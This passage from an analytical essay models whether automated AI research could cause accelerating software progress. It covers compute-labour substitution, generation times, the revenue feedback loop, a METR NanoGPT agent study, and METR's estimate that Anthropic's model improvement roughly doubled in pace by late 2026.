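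If experimental compute had instead stayed constant over the historical period, counting only researchers would give exactly α · r. This is the return that applies to a future with fixed hardware, so no further correction would be needed.

Most of the software estimates come from fields where economists counted paper authors. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, compute has probably grown faster than the number of authors, which would make the estimates of r too high. The bias is probably smaller for SAT solvers and linear programming, where experiments need less compute. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues counted tests but not developers. If the number of developers grew more slowly than the number of tests, the estimate of 0.83 is probably too low.

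Forethought's adjusted estimates already include a reduction for fixed compute, so multiplying them by α would count it twice. The size of that reduction is debatable, though. Tom Davidson lowered his figure from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. If compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, that reduction would be right for a labour share of three quarters. With a share of one third, the figure should have fallen to about 1.3.

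According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Garicano and Imas measure research effort by total spending, which includes compute. Bloom and colleagues measure effort by dividing spending by wages. The result exceeds the actual headcount because the budget also pays for equipment and materials, according to an analysis published by the OECD.

Dividing spending by wages works poorly for AI research because the price of computing falls quickly while wages don't. Suppose a laboratory triples its spending in a year, with two thirds of the money going to compute. Wages stay constant and computing gets 30 percent cheaper. Its research inputs then grow about 3.8-fold, but dividing spending by wages shows them only tripling. If efficiency also triples, the correct r is 0.82 rather than 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that no existing price index suits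 AI research and suggest that laboratories construct their own.

Arguments about recent progress face the same difficulty in assigning credit. *Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to spending on compute, which seems to be growing faster than the capabilities of its models. METR ruled out one version of this explanation, in which faster growth in training compute caused Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025.

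### Pricing a better model in extra copies

Cunningham and colleagues' other method, which uses spending instead of uplift surveys, takes compute's share into account from the start. If K is the amount of inference compute for research and C the capability of the models, the effective number of AI researchers is

N = K · C^γ

The exponent γ measures how much capability is worth compared with additional copies. One more ECI point multiplies N by e^γ, so the paper's figure of roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers per point corresponds to a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If S is inference compute's share of research spending, the response of research effort to one ECI point is

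m = γ · S

The table gives the resulting loop strengths, with r at 1 and 6.5 ECI points for each unit of log efficiency.

| Inference compute's share of research spending | Loop strength if γ = 0.15 | Loop strength if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One third | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| One half | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| All of it | 0.98 | 1.95 |

If γ is 0.3, progress accelerates only once inference makes up just over half of all research spending. If γ is 0.2, the threshold is 77 percent. If γ is 0.15, even spending everything on inference isn't quite enough.

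If AI replaced every human researcher and took over their share of the budget, but no money moved from experiments to inference, inference would account for one third of spending. The loop strength would then be between 0.33 and 0.65. The lower figure matches the simplest model with full automation because, at a γ of 0.15, the 4.5 ECI points added by a doubling of training efficiency have about the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers, as that model assumes. At a γ of 0.3, they have the effect of almost quadrupling it.

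Better algorithms might also let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. If inference became more efficient at the same rate as training, each doubling would multiply the laboratory's AI labour by roughly four to eight. The loop strength with full automation would then be between 0.66 and 0.98. At the top of that range, an r only slightly above one would be enough for acceleration. Compute's share is therefore strong evidence that AI assistance isn't sustaining an acceleration now, but much weaker evidence that full automation couldn't.

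The highest values depend on extra copies being useful. Naam argues that running more agents in parallel mainly saves time, and that the gains on harder problems diminish quickly and may stop. If so, the increase in copies from better inference algorithms would add little. But γ might also be higher than 0.3, because it would take a great many copies of an old model to match a better one. Laboratories would have less reason to spend money on copies, so S would be lower. The product γ · S could therefore be higher or lower than in the table.

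### Whether the shares will stay the same

Spending shares from 2024 describe research that people did almost entirely without AI, and they will change as AI takes over more of the work. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference has risen 100-fold, which Cunningham and colleagues count among the best evidence for acceleration. A laboratory that spends its money well would shift its compute this way only if AI labour had become much more valuable to it.

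The current level is hard to infer from the size of the increase. Inference's share of research compute must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. If it rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, and compute was two thirds of research spending, inference would now account for about 7 percent of spending. Each ECI point would then add 1 to 2 percent to research effort. If inference had reached half of research compute, it would account for a third of spending, and each point would add 5 to 10 percent.

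The effect on α also depends on where the money for inference comes from. If inference only replaces salaries, AI and human labour together keep the same share of spending, and α doesn't change. If the laboratory moves chips from experiments to coding agents, α rises. OpenAI's figure is a share of research compute, so the share going to other uses, such as experiments, must have fallen, even if the total amount kept growing. But α would have to change a lot to affect the result. If half of research spending goes to AI and human labour combined, a fourfold uplift gives a loop strength of only 0.28.

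AI could also make experiments more productive. It might find designs that answer a question with fewer runs, stop failing runs early, or write code that makes better use of the chips. Surveys of staff productivity probably miss most of this. If experimental compute has two thirds of the weight, doubling what a laboratory learns from each unit of compute raises research effort by 59 percent, the same increase as making its staff four times as productive. The corrected figure of 3 percent per point could therefore be too low.

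If AI had brought both of these gains over the 16 ECI points, the loop strength would be 0.38. For the loop strength to reach one, AI would have had to make each unit of experimental compute about 20 times as productive, in addition to the fourfold uplift. A gain that large would probably noticeably reduce what laboratories need to spend on experiments, though better experiments might also lead them to run more.

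Better training algorithms, whether discovered by people or AI, also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a small test model, the laboratory can run twice as many tests. With full automation, doubling A would then double both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. This seems to remove the need for the correction and restore the original condition that r exceed one.

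Better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need. When economists estimate r from raw amounts of compute, they already count this benefit, because earlier improvements made later ones easier to test and so lowered the measured β. Suppose β would be 0.9 without the benefit, λ is 0.6 and compute's weight is two thirds. The compute savings offset 0.4 of the growing difficulty, so an economist would measure a β of 0.5 and an r of 1.2. Multiplying that r by the labour share of one third gives a loop strength of 0.4. This figure already includes the compute savings, so adding them again would double-count them.

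The loop strength would rise only with an additional benefit, such as AI choosing experiments better than people did. The past benefit could also shrink, because it depends on laboratories learning from small runs, which need less compute as algorithms improve. If laboratories increasingly have to test ideas at the scale of their largest models, and keep using all their training compute for those models, better algorithms won't let them run more tests.

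## Whether a lack of compute would stop the loop

With labour's elasticity fixed at one third, one percent more labour always adds a third of a percent to research effort, even when each researcher has very few chips. That is a reasonable approximation for a fourfold uplift. It could fail badly if AI gave a laboratory a thousand times as much labour on the same chips, because researchers who can't test their ideas may have little useful to do. Whether a lack of compute would stop the loop therefore depends partly on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

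### Replacing experiments with thought

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing gets one percent cheaper relative to staff, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labour. A common formula for research effort assumes that σ is constant:

E = [α · L^ρ + (1−α) · X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

L is labour and X is experimental compute, both measured relative to their starting amounts, so both begin at one. At the starting point, α is labour's elasticity, as before. As σ approaches one, the formula becomes L^α · X^(1−α), the version with constant elasticities. The table shows research effort if compute doesn't grow and α is one third.

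| σ | Effort with 4 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.6 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.8 | 16 | no limit |

The choice of σ matters enormously when labour grows a hundredfold, though hardly at all when it grows fourfold. When σ is below one, labour and compute are what economists call complements. In this case ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and effort can't rise above (1−α)^(1/ρ). When σ is above one, the two are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of compute.

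Labour's elasticity is now α · L^ρ / (α · L^ρ + 1 − α). If AI does all the research and its labour grows in proportion to A, the loop strength is r times this elasticity. If σ is below one, the elasticity falls towards zero, so the loop eventually becomes too weak to sustain acceleration, whatever the value of r. Whitfill and Wu note that explosive growth would then require a negative β, which they find fairly implausible. If σ equals one, progress accelerates when α · r exceeds one, the same condition as with fixed cost shares. If σ is above one, the elasticity rises towards one, and the condition approaches the original requirement that r exceed one.

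Whether σ is above or below one matters less over a limited stretch of progress. Suppose r is 3 and labour and compute start with equal weight, so the loop strength begins at 1.5. If σ is 0.5, the loop strength drops below one once labour has doubled. Labour has to grow 16-fold first if σ is 0.8, and 512-fold if σ is 0.9. A σ slightly below one would therefore still allow a long acceleration. A σ above one can also take a while to help. If r is 1.2, α is one third and σ is 2.6, the loop strength starts at 0.4 and passes one only after labour has grown about 42-fold, though full automation might supply that much labour at once.

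### Opposite estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to infer σ from the way laboratories responded as computing got cheaper. If a laboratory minimises costs, the formula implies that

log(X/L) = σ · log(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p the price of computing. The slope of compute per worker against the relative price of labour, on logarithmic scales, is therefore σ. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and allowed each company to have a different constant. This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute look highly substitutable. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of spending rose.

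But a given amount of compute may yield less useful research as models get bigger. If researchers have to test ideas near the scale of the largest models, their progress depends on how many such tests they can run. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version, which replaces X with research compute divided by training compute. In this version σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The price of a frontier-scale experiment had risen faster than wages, because the experiments had grown faster than chip prices had fallen. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if they couldn't replace these experiments with labour.

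Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive because the data are poor and because it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute. The two versions differ on that second point. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

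The second estimate also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI is almost the reverse, with 90 percent of the compute going to experiments. An error in the ratio would do little harm if the true ratio were constant, but assuming a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show how laboratories respond when it does. The headcounts also include operations and product staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. With only four companies in the data, either estimate would be hard to trust, and σ could still be anywhere between the two.

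Sceptics of a software explosion can also point to the wider economy, where many estimates suggest that labour and capital are complements. Tom Davidson has replied that these estimates may not apply to AI research. A hundred bakers can't do much with one oven, but researchers have some control over how much compute they need. Whitfill and Wu mention that extra labour could be used to choose experiments more carefully, or to do small runs that make the large ones more informative.

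Researchers' guesses tend to support Davidson's side. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites interviews for the AI 2027 forecast, in which researchers thought that a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40 percent. That implies an elasticity of progress to compute of about 0.22, compared with 0.4 if λ is 0.6 and compute's share is two thirds. The paper also cites a survey that asked five researchers about AI that could replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. None of them has worked in a laboratory like that, but their average answer was that overall AI progress would be five times as fast, which works out at about ten times for software. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, so these researchers evidently don't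 think the inputs are such strong complements.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

Fixed compute could also limit the loop if new algorithms only help in training runs larger than the laboratory has the compute for, because discovering them wouldn't improve the next model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found evidence of this pattern among algorithms discovered between 2012 and 2023. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper estimated the yearly gain in pre-training efficiency at 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the same researchers, compares this effect to dark energy because its influence keeps growing with scale.

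The usual calculation assumes that capability depends on the product of efficiency and training compute, A · T. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T is 100. As A rises from 10 to 100, C rises from 1,000 to 10,000, just as it would under the usual assumption. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory gets more training compute. If T then doubles to 200 and A is already at least 200, C quadruples to 40,000. In the three-term condition, k drops to zero when A passes T, and automated research cannot restart the loop on the same chips.

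Real algorithms are unlikely to hit such a hard stop, and the historical pattern might not persist if compute were fixed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed algorithms for large scales because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed budget when the next year's budget would be several times larger. They also couldn't have tested methods that required far more compute than they had. If the supply of chips stopped growing, laboratories could research how to make better use of small runs, as universities already do to some extent.

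Some evidence suggests that progress at a fixed scale can be fast. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. That is a 31-fold speedup in 22 months, or between six- and sevenfold a year, on a task whose scale didn't grow. The speedrun also produced the Muon optimizer, a method for updating a model's weights, which developers later used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

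However, the contributors could borrow ideas from a field whose compute was growing fast, and the starting code probably left room for many easy improvements. The speedrun shows that fixed scale doesn't rule out rapid progress, but it can't show how long such progress would last at the frontier.

### Where agents stopped improving NanoGPT

The same speedrun tests whether AI agents can keep finding improvements when they have plenty of compute. METR (2026) measured the agents' "expenditure horizon", the budget at which they and human researchers achieve the same gain. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

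To estimate the cost of human improvements, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. Their answers implied that each further one percent improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six agents, starting from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each agent had continuous access to four machines with Nvidia H100 chips, and METR counted the cost of both the chips and the inference.

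The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which corresponds to a speed-up of a little over one percent. Runs with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR retested their final code, it was no faster than the original. The apparent gains came from selecting lucky runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, though the speedrun's maintainer considered only about 70 percent of the best models' contributions good enough to merge. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the speedrun, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

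Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks the agents wasted a lot of compute and could have found the same improvements for less money. Cheaper experiments would reduce the cost of reaching each level of improvement without raising the level at which progress flattened out. The agents in this study therefore ran out of improvements they could find before they ran out of compute.

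Cunningham and Manish Shetty's "apple-picking" model explains why running the agents again doesn't produce the same gain. Some improvements are within an agent's reach and others aren't, like apples on low and high branches. An agent may collect the low ones faster and more cheaply than a person can, but once they are gone, a second agent of the same kind finds little. The model predicts that agents will beat people on small budgets and lose to them on large ones. It also predicts that an agent's advantage depends on how much work earlier agents have done, but not on how much people have done.

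If this is right, extra copies can't sustain the loop by themselves, and each generation of AI has to reach improvements that the last one couldn't.

METR's study provides little evidence about how much agents help when they work with people, which is how laboratories mostly use them. NanoGPT is also unusually easy to experiment on. A training run takes under two minutes, while testing a change to a frontier model may require millions of dollars of compute. On the other hand, the study includes no model newer than Opus 4.8. The Decoder notes that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably, both of which should raise the horizon. The horizon rose from zero for GPT-5 to thousands of dollars for its successors, which suggests that it can rise quickly.

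### How far progress could run on fixed chips

Davidson and Houlden simulate progress at a laboratory where AI has taken over all research and the stock of compute never grows. They define this takeover as the survey does, with 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold. They also assume a σ of one, which means that fixed compute slows progress but never caps it.

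The first parameter is the jump in the pace of software progress when this AI arrives. In Davidson and Houlden's median model, labour and compute have equal weight and λ is 0.6. Thirty times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, because some of their work overlaps. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Together, the two effects make progress about 15 times as fast. With a labour weight of one third, the combined multiplier is about 6. After comparing several methods, Davidson and Houlden settle on a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

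After the jump, each doubling of software takes

2^(p · (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p is λ · α, the response of the pace to extra labour, with a range from 0.15 to 0.6 and a median of 0.3. The return r already includes a reduction for fixed compute and has the median of 1.2 that Davidson derived from past research. The simulation lowers r by the same amount with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limit of what software can do.

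Estimates of that limit are mostly guesswork. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the AI took 10^28 operations to train, compared with about 10^24 for a human's lifetime of learning. Training could therefore become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They add gains from better data and from escaping the physical constraints on brains, for a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that the historical record contains nothing close to this. The best example they mention is a hundredfold gain in training efficiency for GPT-2 over three years.

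Drawing these parameters at random many times, they find a probability of about 60 percent that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress at least ten. These years are measured at the recent overall rate of progress, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. Software alone would therefore have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to produce three years of progress in one year, and twenty times as fast to produce ten.

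The median jump of 8 is enough for the first outcome even if progress doesn't accelerate afterwards. At the median values, the second doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the first, and the gain shrinks as r falls. Reaching twenty times the recent pace requires a bigger jump or much higher returns. The headline figure of 60 percent therefore depends at least as much on the jump at the moment of automation as on whether the loop strength exceeds one. If σ were 0.5 and the weights were equal, the 900-fold increase in labour could at most double research effort, and neither outcome would be likely.

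The estimated jump may also be too large because weaker AI will already have sped up research and found many of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI improves gradually before it takes over all research, and their broad conclusions didn't change.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical. According to Davidson and Houlden, they doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. A tenfold gain equals about 15 ECI points, or roughly a year of progress at the recent rate. Three years of progress would be about a thousandfold gain in effective compute. So the disagreement is more about whether automation would produce one year's worth of progress or several than about whether it would produce a burst at all.

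### The time each round takes

In most of these models, a small improvement in algorithms immediately makes the AI researchers slightly better. In practice, someone has to find the improvement, train a model with it and put that model to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a Forethought paper, uses "generation time" for the time one round of the loop takes, and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

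If A starts at one and improves continuously at a rate of A², it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If improvements instead come in rounds that each take one unit of time and add A² at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after any number of rounds. As long as each round takes a fixed amount of time, A cannot become infinite on a finite date, however large the improvements become.

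For A to become infinite on a finite date, the generation times must add up to a finite total while A grows without limit. If generations take 2 years, then 1, then 6 months, and so on, infinitely many would fit into 4 years. But if they take 1 year, then a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, the total has no limit. Once the generation time can't shrink any further, progress may still accelerate for a while, but it can't become infinite on a finite date. The paper concludes that growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite on a finite date is the default case, although it looked like a curiosity in the continuous equations.

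Fixed compute makes the generation time harder to reduce, because a training run of a given size takes a set time on a given number of chips. A laboratory can use more efficient algorithms to finish sooner or to train a better model, but it can't use the same gain for both. Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in a version of their simulation and still found that three years of progress in one year was likely, while ten years' worth was somewhat unlikely. Some rounds can also be much shorter than a full training run. AI might fine-tune an existing model or improve the software around it, although these methods may allow less improvement overall.

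*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit when research is fast enough. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work at once, but still considers a technological explosion probable once AI automates research. These constraints slow the loop rather than stop it, but over a year or two the difference may not matter much.

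### When revenue buys chips

Laboratories can add chips as their models improve, because better models bring in revenue and attract investors, and the money pays for more compute. That compute then improves the next models. Because compute is part of the loop, the loop can be strong enough for progress to accelerate even if better algorithms alone can't sustain the acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this case. Let y be the proportional increase in a laboratory's budget for each additional ECI point, and s the share of research spending that goes to experimental and inference compute. If one ignores data, which they treat as another input that money can buy, their condition becomes

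r · m · k + y · k + r · k · y · s > 1

The first term is the loop through algorithms. In the second, revenue buys training compute, which raises capability directly. This term uses k because the paper assumes that training compute and algorithmic efficiency raise capability equally. In the third, revenue buys compute for research, which leads to better algorithms and then better models.

They leave the estimate to future work, but their other figures allow a rough one. They report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models account for all of that growth, revenue rises about 8 percent per ECI point, at 14 points a year. With r at 1, k at 6.5 and s at two thirds, the second term is about 0.51 and the third about 0.34. Adding the corrected 0.19 for the algorithm loop gives 1.04, just above the threshold.

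This total is too uncertain to tell whether the loop is above or below one. If better models account for only half of the revenue growth, and the rest comes from existing models reaching more customers, the total falls to about 0.61. If the slope is 5 instead of 6.5, it falls to about 0.80. Laboratories' budgets also differ from their revenue because much of their money comes from investors, who can respond to expected progress long before customers pay for it, and who can also withdraw. Still, the calculation suggests that the loop through spending may currently be several times as strong as the one through algorithms.

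A single company can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry can't. If every laboratory's revenue triples while chip factories expand more slowly, part of the money goes into higher prices. New factories, power plants and data centres also take years to build, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the one through software. Local opposition can also delay construction. They cite a report in The Economist that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

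### Research that feeds other research

AI can also help design better chips, which speed up software research, and the improved software can then help design even better chips. Two kinds of research can accelerate together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose that a one percent rise in the level of either technology increases the flow of improvements in its own field by 0.6 percent and in the other by 0.5 percent. Each field would slow down by itself. But if both technologies advance by one percent, both flows rise by 1.1 percent, so progress accelerates in both fields.

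*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* extends this reasoning to the whole economy, including the loop in which higher output pays for more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set out the calibration in a later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The result depends on labour's share of the economy, the strength of diminishing returns in each kind of research, and the share of each sector's tasks that AI can perform. Growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

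If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, 13 percent would be enough for explosive growth, and 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring explosive growth closer as automating one in final goods production, because returns in hardware research have diminished so slowly. In one simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

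These thresholds look low partly because the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks that AI performs and those that only people can. If the elasticity were below one, the human tasks would become a bottleneck, so each further increase in AI labour would add less to output and growth would fade. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but they show that AI could still overcome them by taking over new tasks fast enough. They also warn that if the economy is only slightly above the threshold, output could take many decades to become infinite, even though growth is already explosive.

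## What progress data from the laboratories show

The estimates so far calculate the loop strength from its parts, but one can also infer it from the pace of progress. If the loop strength were above one, improvement in capabilities would accelerate by more than growth in staff and compute could explain. In late 2026, METR looked for signs of acceleration in internal data that Anthropic let it examine.

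### How a loop below one can double the pace

Cunningham and colleagues derive an equation for how the growth rate of efficiency changes over time. Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_E the growth rate of research effort. In the notation of the Jones law, the equation is

yearly change in log g_A = λ · g_E − β · g_A

Growing effort pushes the growth rate up, and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas pulls it down. Some of the growth in effort comes from outside the loop, because the laboratory hires people and buys chips. Call this part g_out. The rest comes from better AI and equals m · k · g_A. Substituting both into the equation gives

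yearly change in log g_A = λ · g_out − β · (1 − loop strength) · g_A

When the loop strength is above one, the last term adds to the growth rate, so progress speeds up even if g_out is zero. When it is below one, the last term lowers the growth rate, but progress can still speed up if staff and compute grow fast enough to make up for it.

For example, suppose that λ and β are both 0.6, that staff and compute triple every year, and that AI doesn't help with research. The two terms cancel, and efficiency triples every year. If AI then becomes useful and the loop strength rises to 0.5, the drag halves. Progress is about a third faster after one year and 1.8 times as fast after three. It gradually approaches twice its original pace, where the terms cancel again and the acceleration ends. If the laboratory then stopped hiring and buying chips, progress would slow.

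Coding agents could also raise research effort all at once. If λ is 0.6, a 3.2-fold jump in effort doubles the pace of progress, even without further feedback. In a single year of data, this jump would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration. Distinguishing the two would take several more years of data, or a period in which staff and compute hardly grew.

Capability scores can also rise faster because a laboratory puts more compute into its training runs, so the test needs data on training compute, experimental compute and staff as well as on the models. Laboratories publish very little of this data, which is why METR's access mattered.

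### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units companies use to measure usage of their models), which METR used mostly for data analysis.

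Anthropic tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that METR estimated AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall conclusion is slightly more cautious. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

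METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up. Staff told METR that AI mostly advanced research by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

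Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the key evidence. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. It lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but says that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it all.

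Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that speeding up other developers would make the risks worse. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

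This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it leaves outsiders with the estimate and little of the evidence for it. Infobae notes that METR itself acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. The report is still better evidence than a company's statement about itself, since METR drew its own conclusions and published some that were unwelcome to Anthropic.

### How firm is the factor of two?

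The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. METR's data included three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the internal models undermine an argument that could be made from public models alone, that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the trend.

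Leaving these models out would cause a different problem, because they are the best evidence on the most recent months. Their effect on the estimate also appears small. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes the difference from its own estimate of 1.9 to the newer models. Both estimates are well inside METR's confidence interval.

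The choice of method matters more. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggests two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores are a weaker guide to Anthropic's progress.

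METR also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling could be a return to a normal pace. The AECI measures performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much more useful the models have become.

Higher spending could still explain part of the acceleration, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute. Growth in compute for experiments and inference could have sped up, and Anthropic has had plenty of new money to pay for it. Benjamin Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

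The growth-rate equation gives an idea of how much this could explain. Suppose experimental compute has two thirds of the weight in research effort and begins to grow fivefold a year instead of threefold. If staff kept growing at the old rate and λ and β were both 0.6, algorithmic progress would be about 16 percent faster after a year. That gain is much too small to account for a doubling, but it would fit within the 20 percent of the acceleration that METR doesn't attribute to AI.

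### Anthropic's own statements

Anthropic estimated a smaller speed-up in its earlier reports. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that risks from automated research were low, relying partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the conclusion inadequately supported. It considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed it. It also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI fully automates research.

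In August, Anthropic reported that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer registered improvements in the models (Benzinga, 2026).

The private version of the August report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall acceleration of its research could plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from the same private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research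 group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

The next figures were higher, or at least more definite. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times. Then came figures of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR. The figures differ partly because the models were newer, but also because they measure different things.

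Anthropic's August statement compares its research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR's figure of 1.9 is the ratio of recent progress to past progress. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, progress without that added help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI's added contribution would therefore be a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). This excludes any help AI was already giving before October 2025, so its full effect could be larger. Still, a company could honestly report less than a twofold effect from AI while its models were improving twice as fast as before.

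The distinction matters for safety policy because Anthropic has committed itself to thresholds for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After she read the November report and Anthropic's safety policy, it looked to her as if Anthropic had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

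Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts fully recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR gives this some support, since it saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. But METR changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in this conclusion. The extrapolation also assumes that the growth rate itself will keep rising, and one year of faster progress is little evidence for that.

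### What a doubled pace implies for the 15 percent threshold

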